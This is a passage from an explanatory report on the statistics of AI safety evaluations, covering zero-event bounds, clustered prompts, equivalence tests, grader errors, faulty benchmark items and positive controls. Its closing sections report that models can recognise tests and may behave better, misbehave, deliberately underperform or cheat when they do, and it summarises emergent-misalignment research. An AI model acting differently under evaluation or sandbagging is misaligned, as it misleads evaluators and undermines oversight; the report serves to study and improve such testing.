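With a threshold of 0.01, the same clean run misses the threshold if the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, and meets it if the acceptable rate is a tenth of the unacceptable one or zero. The number of clean responses needed is roughly −ln(threshold) / (*p₁* − *p₀*), where *p₁* is the unacceptable rate and *p₀* is the acceptable one. Lowering the acceptable rate from half the unacceptable rate to zero therefore only halves the number needed, but the number grows quickly as the two rates approach each other. Distinguishing 1% from 0.9% would take 4,562 clean responses.

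The choice of acceptable rate matters most when the run produces a harmful response. If the acceptable rate is zero, a single harmful response rules it out, provided the grader was right. If the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a single harmful response in 520 still favours that rate over 1% by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 0.5% rate would produce two or three on average, and one with a 1% rate about five.

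A rate of zero is also hard to defend for a language model, because such models generate text at random from many possibilities. Nazeri and colleagues observe that the probability of a harmful output is rarely exactly zero, even after safety training. An evaluator should use a rate they would be content with, and check whether the verdict stays the same when that rate changes from half the unacceptable rate to a tenth of it. For rarer harms, the test is often too small to give a verdict whichever rate is used. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, a clean run on 520 prompts gives ratios of 0.77, 0.63 and 0.59 for comparison rates of half the unacceptable rate, a tenth of it, and zero, all far above 0.01.

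### When prompts resemble one another

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Similar prompts, such as the 10 wordings of each of the 10 requests, add less information than the same number of independent prompts. Statisticians call a group of such prompts a cluster.

The standard correction divides the number of trials by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

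Here *m* is the average number of trials in a cluster, and *ρ* is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how alike results within a cluster are. *ρ* is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose 520 prompts come from 52 templates, 10 from each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, so the test gives about as much information as 274 independent prompts. If the behaviour never appears in the test, the upper bound on its rate is 1.09% rather than 0.57%.

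Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. The design effect describes how clustering increases the variance of an average, and the probability of seeing no harm at all follows a slightly different rule. The more careful approach is a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies from cluster to cluster. For the 52 templates, the two methods give these upper bounds:

| Intra-cluster correlation | Design effect | Bound from the design effect | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
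|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.09% | 0.82% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

If the decision value is 1%, whether the test can exclude it depends on the method. At a correlation of 0.1, the test excludes a 1% rate under the beta-binomial model but not under the shortcut. The tipping point, above which the test no longer excludes that rate, is a correlation of about 0.17 for the beta-binomial model and about 0.08 for the shortcut.

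An evaluator needs some idea of the correlation to know which side of the tipping point a test is on. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on real benchmarks, both in the ordinary way and with a formula that allows for clusters, though these benchmarks measure accuracy rather than harm. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

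The square of this ratio is the design effect. DROP's is about 9, so its 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. If the clusters are of roughly equal size, the correlations within clusters are about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. If harmful responses clustered as strongly as MGSM's answers did, a run with no harmful responses on the 520 prompts wouldn't exclude a 1% harm rate under either method.

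A run with no harmful responses can't be used to estimate how strongly responses in the same cluster are correlated. Miller's formula corrects for clustering by multiplying the deviations from the average score for every pair of questions in the same cluster, then adding up the products. If every response is harmless, every deviation is zero, so the correction is zero too. The evaluator therefore has to take the correlation from another test, ideally one in which a similar model produced some harmful responses, or assume the worst and count clusters instead of prompts. With 52 templates, the worst-case assumption gives an upper bound of 5.6% on the rate of harmful responses.

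Repeated responses to the same prompt also form a cluster. They are worth collecting because a prompt that gives a safe response once may give a harmful one if sampled a hundred times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that evaluators usually take only one or a few outputs per prompt, and reports that repeated sampling eventually produced a harmful output for significantly more prompts. But if responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect makes 5,200 responses, ten to each of 520 prompts, equivalent to only about 1,400 independent trials. Collecting more responses to those prompts could not raise that total above about 1,730.

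### The expected limit and the observed limit

A test can by luck exclude more than its design would normally allow. Particle physicists have long had to deal with this, because they look for rare events by counting signals in a detector, and ordinary background processes produce some of those signals. Feldman and Cousins describe an experiment that expects 3.5 background events and records only 2 events in total. Its 90% upper limit on the number of rare events is 2.7. If there were no rare events to find, the same experiment would on average report a limit of 4.6.

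The low limit comes from a chance shortage of background events, which can make a worse experiment look better. By Feldman and Cousins's method, an experiment that records no events has an upper limit of 2.44 if it has no background, but 1.08 if it has 3 expected background events. They don't recommend discarding the lower figure, since the method has the stated error rate over many experiments, but they do recommend that physicists who record fewer events than the expected background also publish the average limit that experiments of the same design would get with no real signal. They call this average the experiment's "sensitivity".

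In an AI evaluation, a grader's false alarms are most similar to background. If there are none and the model never causes harm, every run is clean and the expected limit equals the observed one. The two can differ if the evaluator instead assumes that the model has a low but acceptable harm rate. For example, if the true rate is 0.2% and the test has 520 independent prompts, the upper bound would average 0.90% over many repeats. The test would usually fail to exclude a decision value of 0.6%, but it has a 35% chance of a clean run, which would lower the bound to 0.57% and let the model pass.

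The evaluator may report the 0.57%, since it is a valid 95% bound if they chose the method beforehand. They should put the 0.90% and the 0.2% they assumed next to it, so readers can see that a repeat of the test would probably not reach the same conclusion.

This matters more when a developer runs many tests and highlights the best results. Suppose a developer tests a model for 20 kinds of harm with 520 independent prompts each, and the true rate is 0.6% for every one. There is a 59% chance that at least one test finds no harmful behaviour, and its upper bound of 0.57% will then be below the true rate. A reader who sees only that test can't tell that the bound is wrong, which is a good reason to publish the counts for all 20.

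## What a test can exclude about a difference between models or groups

Many safety questions are about a difference, such as whether a new model deceives users more often than the old one, or whether people with access to a model do better at a dangerous task than people without it. Researchers have often run such comparisons without checking that they had enough data. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Dallas Card and colleagues reviewed experiments in natural language processing and concluded that many were too small to detect the improvements the researchers were looking for.

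Miller gives a formula for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a design would detect with a stated power:

*δ* = [*z*(α/2) + *z*(β)] × √[(*ω*² + *σ₁*²/*K₁* + *σ₂*²/*K₂*) / *n*]

- *δ* is the minimum detectable effect, as a difference between the two models' average scores.
- *z*(α/2) is the number of standard errors by which an estimate must differ from zero to be significant. It is 1.96 at the 5% level.
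- *z*(β) is the extra distance needed to reach the desired power. It is 0.84 for 80% power.
- *n* is the number of independent questions.
- *K₁* and *K₂* are the numbers of answers that each model gives to each question.
- *σ₁*² and *σ₂*² measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question again, averaged over questions.
- *ω*² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. It equals the variance of the first model's expected scores, plus the variance of the second's, minus twice their covariance.

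With the usual two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. In Miller's first example, neither model's score on a question varies between attempts, and *ω*² is 1/9. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, the evaluator needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 questions. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many questions.

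Miller gets the 1/9 by assuming that each model's expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. This seems to be a slip, because under those assumptions his formula gives 1/12, which would require only about 727 questions. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. The figure of 969 questions is still correct for an *ω*² of 1/9, but the difference between the two counts shows how much the required number of questions depends on *ω*², which evaluators rarely know. Miller suggests estimating it from earlier results.

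### Comparing the models question by question

The formula includes a covariance because Miller assumes a paired analysis, which compares the two models' results on each question before averaging. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and one gets 800 right and the other 770. An analyst who has only these totals would find a 3-point difference that is not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 6.6 points.

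An analyst who has the result for each question might find that the models were both right or both wrong on 870 of them. On the other 130, the stronger model alone was right 80 times and the weaker model alone 50 times. The difference is still 3 points, but pairing the results by question narrows its interval to between 0.8 and 5.2, so it is significant. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both models. It narrows the interval more when the models find the same questions hard, and it requires no new data. Miller asks developers to publish the correlation between two models' scores, so that readers who can't see the result for each question can still calculate the paired standard error.

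Comparisons between groups of people usually can't use pairing, because each person belongs to only one group. If about half of the people in each group succeed at a task, the smallest difference that a study with 100 people per group can detect with 80% power is about 20 percentage points. The biology trial discussed in a later section is in this situation.

### More answers or more questions

Miller's second example has 198 questions and models whose answers vary. If the models' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *σ*² is 1/6 for each. Miller keeps *ω*² at 1/9 and reports that taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (The formula gives 13.3 and 7.6, which the table uses.)

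| Answers per question from each model | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 points |
| 2 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 6.7 |
| No limit | 6.6 |

Collecting more answers per question soon stops helping because, as with a single model's score, it leaves the variation between questions (here *ω*²) unchanged. Ten answers to each of 198 questions make 1,980 answers per model. With one answer to each of 1,980 different questions instead, the minimum detectable difference would be 4.2 points. Repeated answers make most sense when questions are scarce, for example because experts have to write them. They also keep helping when the target is benchmark accuracy, because *ω*² then drops out. In that case, ten answers per question would reduce the minimum detectable difference from 11.5 points to 3.6.

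When a model answers a multiple-choice question in a single token without reasoning first, the evaluator can read the probability it assigns to the right answer. This is as precise as sampling the model's answer to that question an unlimited number of times.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero as another way to remove the randomness. In his example, a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At zero temperature the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and sampling more answers per question can't reduce it. Zero temperature can also change the average score, which would rise from 67% to 75% if the chances were spread evenly between one third and 1.

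### The equivalence test and its three verdicts

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 3 points, one test assumes that the new model is worse by at least 3 points, and the other assumes that it is better by at least 3 points. The evaluator can claim equivalence only by rejecting both assumptions. If *d* is the estimated difference, *s* its standard error and Δ the margin, this requires:

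(*d* + Δ) / *s* > 1.645 and (*d* − Δ) / *s* < −1.645

Two one-sided tests rule out a difference of Δ or more in either direction exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side. The overall error rate is still at most 5%, since the true difference can't be beyond both margins at once. If only a deterioration matters, the evaluator can run just the test for that side.

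Together with the ordinary significance test, this gives three possible verdicts: the data show a difference, they bound it below the margin, or they are inconclusive. With Miller's 969 questions the standard error is 1.07 points. For a 3-point margin, the verdict therefore depends on the estimate as follows:

- **Difference shown:** the estimate is more than 2.1 points from zero, so the 95% interval excludes zero.
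- **Difference bounded below the margin:** the estimate is within 1.2 points of zero, so the 90% interval lies inside the margin.
- **Inconclusive:** the estimate is between 1.2 and 2.1 points from zero.

The evaluator can work out the chance of each verdict before running the test:

| True difference | Difference shown | Bounded below 3 points | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 75% | 20% |
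| 1 point | 15% | 57% | 28% |
| 2 points | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| 3 points | 80% | 5% | 15% |

A design with 80% power to detect a 3-point difference has slightly less than 80% power to rule out a difference that large, even if the models are equal. Reaching 80% power to rule it out would take about 1,060 questions if the true difference were zero, and about 1,720 if it were 1 point. An evaluator who wants to show that a new model is no different should plan for the larger number, because two models are rarely exactly equal.

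*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) contains a real example of each verdict. Zhang and Yang studied how the scores of research proposals change when a newer version of a language model replaces the old one as grader. They expressed the differences in standard deviations of the scores and set no margin in advance, so the table uses 0.2 standard deviations for illustration.

| Question | Estimate | 95% interval | Verdict |
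|---|---|---|---|
| Does Qwen 3.6 grade differently from Qwen 3.5? | −0.310 | −0.487 to −0.146 | Difference shown |
| Does giving both versions the same facts reduce the gap between them? | 0.060 | −0.039 to 0.158 | Bounded below 0.2 |
| For two versions of Mistral, does a list of a proposal's known flaws reduce the gap more than a list from another proposal? | −0.082 | −0.493 to 0.329 | Inconclusive |

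For the shared facts, the standard error is about 0.051. The two test statistics are (0.060 + 0.2) / 0.051, or about 5.1, and (0.060 − 0.2) / 0.051, or about −2.8. Both tests pass, and the 90% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.14. For the two versions of Mistral, the 90% interval runs from −0.43 to 0.26, which is consistent with a large effect in either direction. Zhang and Yang list this result as "null" in one table but say in an appendix that it should be read as inconclusive, and the interval supports the second reading.

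The Qwen result shows that the newer grader is more lenient, but not that the change exceeds 0.2, because the interval includes smaller changes. A result shows that a difference is large enough to matter only if the whole interval lies beyond the margin. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applied this stricter standard to 25 language-model graders. Each grader judged the same items under two wordings of an instruction, and the study measured how much less often its verdicts agreed across the two wordings than across repeated runs of one wording. The threshold for a meaningful loss of agreement was 2 percentage points. The average loss met the standard on two of four tasks when the study treated graders from the same company as a cluster, and would have met it on all four if the study had treated all 25 as independent.

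A difference can also be real but negligible, like the reading app's gain in the trial with 10,000 pupils per group. The interval then excludes zero but lies inside the margin.

### Bounds without a margin

Zhang and Yang had no equivalence margin, so they reported the smallest margin at which each equivalence test would have passed. For the shared facts, it was 0.143 standard deviations. They call these margins "exclusion bounds" and do not declare equivalence, because the margins come from the data.

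Reporting the exclusion bound is a sensible way to present a null result when nobody has agreed on a decision value. Readers can compare the bound with the effect size they care about and see, for example, that the data exclude effects of 0.2 but not 0.1. But even a weak test has an exclusion bound (0.427 for the Mistral comparison), so the bound can't replace a decision value fixed in advance.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) also reports a bound rather than just a non-significant result. The study altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models in some runs and asked the models whether anything had changed. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a model's report points more strongly to a change in an altered run than in an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. AUROC was about 50.07% over 11,216 pairs of runs, compared with 50% for guessing,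 and an equivalence test bounded the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

That bound is very tight. If the reports were plain yes-or-no answers, it would imply that the two answers in a pair differed only about 1% of the time. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same answer in every trial that could be scored, yet its stated confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 64.7%. The bound therefore limits only how much the models' direct answers reveal. Because it pools the models, it limits their average and not each model separately.

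### Why the detectable effect is not a bound

Only the confidence interval shows which differences the data exclude. The minimum detectable effect describes the design, so a nonsignificant result from a design with 80% power to detect a 3-point difference does not show that the difference is smaller than 3 points.

If the 969-question comparison gives an estimate of 2.0 points, the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1. The result is not significant, but it doesn't exclude a difference of 3 or even 4 points. An estimate of 0.3 would give an interval from −1.8 to 2.4, which excludes a 3-point difference, even though the minimum detectable effect is the same in both cases. Regulators of generic drugs once accepted a non-significant difference from a study with adequate power as evidence of equivalence. In 1987 the statistician Donald Schuirmann compared that rule with the two one-sided tests procedure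 and argued for the latter.

The same problem occurs in Zhang and Yang's data. One comparison tested whether real facts reduced the gap between graders more than irrelevant facts did. The design had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.144 standard deviations, but the nonsignificant result excluded only effects larger than 0.174. The minimum detectable effect can also mislead in the other direction. In an exploratory comparison, the estimate of 0.214 was below the minimum detectable effect of 0.222, yet the 95% interval, from 0.059 to 0.368, excluded zero. This can happen because an estimate has to be only 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, whereas the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors.

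Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated a minimum detectable effect for each combination of grader and task. Of the 87 combinations in which the grader agreed with itself often enough to analyse, 36 had an estimate smaller than the minimum detectable effect. They call these results "uninformative rather than null". The label is useful because a small estimate doesn't prove there is no effect, but it is too broad. After a correction for multiple testing, 68 of the 87 estimates were significant, so at least 17 of the 36 "uninformative" results were significant.

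An informative null result can also receive this label. For the grader Qwen 3.6 Flash on the task of choosing the more relevant passage, the estimated change in agreement was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 1.8. The interval's width implies a minimum detectable effect of about 2.3 points, which is above the paper's 2-point threshold, so the result would count as uninformative under the rule. But the interval excludes any change of 2 points or more in either direction.

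### Why power calculated from the result adds nothing

Power calculated from the observed effect, which Lakens advises against, goes wrong for a different reason, as John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey explained in *The Abuse of Power* (2001). For a z-test, let *z* be the estimate divided by its standard error. The p-value depends only on the size of *z*. If the analyst assumes that the true effect equals the observed one, the power depends only on the size of *z* as well, so each p-value corresponds to exactly one value of observed power:

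| p-value | Power calculated from the observed effect |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 6% |

At the 5% significance level, observed power is at most about 50% for every non-significant result, whether the study had 20 questions or 20,000. Low observed power therefore doesn't explain why a result was non-significant.

Hoenig and Heisey also pointed out that observed power is misleading as support for a null result, because it rises as the estimate moves away from zero. In the 969-question comparison, an estimate of 2.0 points has an observed power of 46%, and an estimate of 0.3 points has one of 6%. Anyone who treats a null result as better evidence of no effect when observed power is higher would have to conclude that the larger estimate is the better evidence that the models are equal. Hoenig and Heisey recommended confidence intervals and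 equivalence tests instead.

### Severity

In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos proposed another account of what a non-significant result supports. They argued that data support a claim to the extent that the test would probably have contradicted the claim if it were false. They call this the severity with which the claim has passed the test.

Take the claim that the true difference is less than *D*. Its severity is the probability that the test would have given a larger estimate than it did if the true difference were exactly *D*:

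Severity = Φ[(*D* − *d*) / *s*]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard errors into a probability. These are the severities for the two non-significant results from the 969-question comparison:

| Claim about the true difference | Severity if the estimate is 0.3 | Severity if the estimate is 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 point | 74% | 18% |
| Less than 2 points | 94% | 50% |
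| Less than 3 points | 99% | 82% |
| Less than 4 points | Over 99.9% | 97% |

The power to detect a 3-point difference is 80% whichever result occurs. Severity depends on the observed estimate, so it differs between the two results. Among non-significant results, severity is lowest when the estimate just misses significance, where it equals the power of 80%.

The value of *D* at which severity reaches 95% is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which is 2.1 points for the estimate of 0.3 and 3.8 for the estimate of 2.0. A full table of severities therefore contains the same information as the upper limits at every confidence level. Mayo and Spanos object that a single interval treats all the values inside it alike. For the estimate of 2.0, the two-sided 95% interval includes both 1 point and 4 points, but the data support the claim that the difference is below 4 much more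 strongly than the claim that it is below 1.

For an evaluator with one decision value and a fixed error rate, the interval is enough, and severity adds little except a clearer interpretation. Severity is more useful when a report's readers have different decision values, since each can look up the severity at their own value. Like a confidence level, severity isn't the probability that the claim is true. It also depends on the standard error, so an evaluator who counts related prompts as independent will overstate the severity of claims that a difference is small.

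### A bound that depended on the number of prompts

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a null result whose bound disappeared for this reason. The preprint studies emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on bad advice in one narrow area makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. One experiment tested whether editing a model's weights could reduce its tendency to give harmful answers more than its ability to portray a villain. If so, developers might be able to remove the tendency while keeping most of the ability.

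Nadaf found no such selective effect. Before the run, Nadaf set an equivalence margin of 0.4 standard deviations and required the 95% interval to lie inside it, a stricter rule than the 90% interval that Zhang and Yang used. The interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139, and the minimum detectable effect was 0.335. Nadaf calls a result like this a "bounded absence", meaning that any effect is smaller than the margin.

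This calculation treated 195 rows of data on harmful answers as independent, but they came from only 75 prompts, each with two or three alternative answers for comparison. The 120 rows on villains likewise came from 24 items, each in five framings. When Nadaf recalculated with prompts and items as the units, the interval widened past the margin and the minimum detectable effect rose above 0.4. If the extra rows added no information, the minimum detectable effect would grow by a factor of at least √(195/75), or about 1.6, to roughly 0.54.

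The estimate still gave no sign of a selective effect, but the result no longer ruled out one as large as the margin, so the verdict changed to inconclusive. Nadaf reports both calculations and keeps the weaker conclusion.

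## Checking that the test would have registered the effect

A clean run on 520 prompts excludes harm rates above 0.57% only if the test can detect the harm in question. If the prompts give the model no opportunity to cause the harm, or the grader doesn't recognise it, the run will be clean however harmful the model is.

Such a test lacks what drug regulators call assay sensitivity. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US regulator's edition of another ICH guideline, defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. When a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial couldn't have shown that it does. This is a problem in fields such as depression, where drugs shown to work in many good trials still often fail to beat a placebo.

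One solution is to give a third group of patients a drug that is already known to work. If that drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the trial could detect an effective drug. Likewise, a trial meant to show that a drug doesn't cause a side effect should ordinarily include a treatment that does. In AI evaluation, the positive control is usually a model that has the harmful behaviour, often because the evaluator trained it to behave that way. The evaluator tests it with the same prompts, settings and grader as the model under test.

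The FDA guideline also notes that researchers have a strong incentive to avoid mistakes that would hide a difference when they hope to show one, but a much weaker incentive when they hope to show none. A developer hoping for a clean result has the weaker incentive, which is a good reason to ask for the control's results along with the model's.

### How often the test finds harm

A positive control supplies only one of the two rates that an evaluator needs. Let *q₁* be the probability that one trial finds harm in a model that has the dangerous property, and *q₀* the probability that it finds harm in an acceptable model. These replace the harm rates in the likelihood ratio for a clean run. Kaur expresses the evidence from each clean trial in bits:

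Evidence per trial = |log₂[(1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *q₀*)]|

Each bit halves the odds that the model has the property, and bits from independent trials add up.

Suppose a red-teaming campaign finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. The chance of a clean campaign is then 0.1 for a dangerous model and 0.9 for an acceptable one, a ratio of 1/9, or 3.17 bits of evidence. If the campaign instead finds "harm" in 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 0.58 bits. The table gives these two cases, which are Kaur's illustrations rather than measurements, and two others.

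| *q₁* | *q₀* | Bits per clean campaign | Clean campaigns needed for a likelihood ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | No number is enough |

A procedure that misses half of all dangerous models but almost never raises a false alarm is better evidence than one that catches 90% of them but flags nearly all the safe ones too. An evaluator who reports only that a procedure catches 90% of dangerous models therefore leaves out the false-alarm rate, which readers also need to interpret the result.

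To measure *q₀*, the evaluator needs a negative control, a model they have good reason to consider acceptable. Kaur thinks *q₀* is the harder rate to estimate, but points out that an upper bound on it is enough to give a lower bound on the evidence.

Estimating both rates also takes a reasonable number of trials. Suppose an evaluator runs ten campaigns against each control and finds harm in nine for one and one for the other, giving estimates of 0.9 for *q₁* and 0.1 for *q₀*. The one-sided 95% bounds are a lower bound of 0.61 for *q₁* and an upper bound of 0.39 for *q₀*, and at those bounds a clean campaign provides only 0.62 bits of evidence. Even finding harm in all ten campaigns would show only that *q₁* is at least 0.74, at the same confidence level.

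### Why an adaptive campaign counts once

The figures in the table are per campaign, not per prompt, because all the probes in an adaptive campaign count as one trial. The probes share one expert's ideas, so if the expert never thinks of the approach that would work, every probe fails. The 90% detection rate is also for a whole campaign, and applying it to each of a hundred probes would turn 3.17 bits into 317. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misapply the method in their own favour.

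Counting campaigns properly makes the zero-event bound very loose, since five clean campaigns exclude only campaign success rates above 45%. But a single campaign can still be strong evidence if its two detection rates are far apart. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to supply 3.17 bits of evidence for distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000.

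### Errors by the grader

Let *s* be the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, *a* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, and *p* the true harm rate. The share of all responses that it flags is:

*f* = *sp* + *a*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Suppose the grader catches 70% of harmful responses and never raises a false alarm. If it flags no responses on 520 prompts, the upper bound on the flagged share is 0.57%, and the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57% / 0.7, or about 0.8%.

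False alarms add a background rate that the evaluator has to subtract. Suppose the same grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and it flags 13 of the 520 responses, or 2.5%. A harmless model would get about 10 flags on average. Subtracting the background gives an estimated harm rate of 0.7%, with an upper bound of about 2.9%. The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. It would be 2.2% if that rate were 1%, and zero if it were 2.5%.

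With only 13 flags, a person can read them all. If the reviewer confirms three, the upper bound falls to 1.48% / 0.7, or 2.1%. The evaluator still has to divide by 0.7 because reviewing flags removes false alarms but can't recover the harmful responses that the grader missed.

Grader errors can also hide a difference between models. Suppose the old medicine chatbot gives excessive doses in 2 of 1,000 responses and the new one in 3. The ratio is 1.5, which is over the 1.25 margin. A grader that catches 70% of the excessive doses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would flag 1.14% of the old model's responses and 1.21% of the new one's. The ratio of flagged responses is only 1.06, so with a large enough test, evaluators would wrongly conclude that the new model was no worse.

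The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. For rare harms, a representative sample is not enough. If 1% of responses are harmful, 200 of them will contain about two harmful ones, too few to estimate a catch rate. The evaluator also needs a set of responses that people have already judged harmful. If the grader catches 70 out of 100 of these, its catch rate could still be as low as 62%, which would raise the bound for the clean run from 0.82% to 0.93%. (Since the catch rate and the harm rate each have a 5% chance of error, the combined bound has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%.)

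A grader that works in one setting can fail in another. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests in their original form and in four other framings, then scored the responses with a keyword rule and a language model. On the original requests, average compliance was 17.9% according to the keyword rule and 18.0% according to the language model. When the prompt described the situation as real, the figures were 17.3% and 12.2%. Across 140 comparisons between a new framing and the original, the keyword rule found one significant difference and the language model found 21. If the language model is the more accurate grader, an evaluator who had compared the graders' average scores only on the original requests would have trusted a rule that missed nearly all the changes.

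### Faulty items

Even when the scoring program works as intended, an item can fail good answers or pass bad ones. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI helped create the benchmark and uses measures of coding progress in its framework for dangerous capabilities.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description. In one case, the hidden tests called a function by a particular name, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

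These faults lower scores. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, even a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a reader could have mistaken the benchmark's limits for a slowdown in the models' progress. This error is unsafe for someone trying to rule out a dangerous level of skill, because it makes models seem less capable than they are.

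Memorisation raises scores. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for some tasks, which suggests that those tasks were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The two errors may not cancel, because their sizes differ from model to model. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

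OpenAI's audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that let wrong answers through. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found both kinds of fault in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement but has since stopped recommending. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate panel of engineers flagged 249. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, so they must have passed at least 56 of the tasks flagged by the pipeline and at least 105 of those flagged by the panel. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions, and others may be unfair but not impossible.

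A positive control for an item is a correct answer that the item should accept. The original fix is a weak control because the tests came with it, so it will pass no matter how strict they are. Correct solutions that other programmers wrote independently are better controls. Deliberately incomplete solutions can show whether the tests are too lenient.

### Test prompts unlike real use

A clean run doesn't limit the harm rate in use if the prompts that trigger the harm are rare in the test but common in use. Suppose the medicine chatbot gives an excessive dose only when a user states a child's weight in pounds, and does so every time. If 1 in 10,000 test prompts mentions pounds, the model has a 95% chance of a clean run on 520 prompts. If half of its users write in pounds, half of the doses it gives them will be too high.

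To apply the test's bound to actual use, the evaluator needs a linking assumption, such as that no kind of prompt is more than three times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use can then be at most three times the rate in the test, so finding no harm on 520 prompts gives a bound of about 1.7%. In the example with pounds, the factor is 5,000, so the bound is useless.

The direction of this error depends on the prompts. Attack prompts probably provoke more harm than ordinary questions, so a clean run on them may well overstate the risk in ordinary use. But the idea that attack prompts provoke more harm is also a linking assumption, and the pounds example shows how it could fail. An evaluator can check it by grading a sample of real conversations, if the developer has them and may use them.

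### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks and asked which came from evaluations. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, assuming the models answered honestly. The rate at which a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning is a lower limit, because it may recognise a test without saying so.

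If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the result can be biased in either direction. The model may behave well for that reason, which makes a null result too reassuring. It may also behave badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences, and the test then overstates the harm. On a capability test, it may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

The evidence on how much behaviour changes is mixed. In the experiment by Nayan and colleagues, 21 of the comparisons (15%) showed significant differences. Describing a situation as real lowered average compliance with harmful requests by 5.8 percentage points, and saying that a grader would assess the response lowered it by 4.8 points. If models simply behaved better in tests, these two statements should have had opposite effects. Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks overstate safety, but this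 pattern doesn't support that as a general rule.

Experiments on particular models provide more direct evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. The suppression may have had other effects, so awareness might not explain the whole change. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, also intervened on awareness inside open-weight models. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a summary of the same work, reports that the effect on safety differed from model to model.

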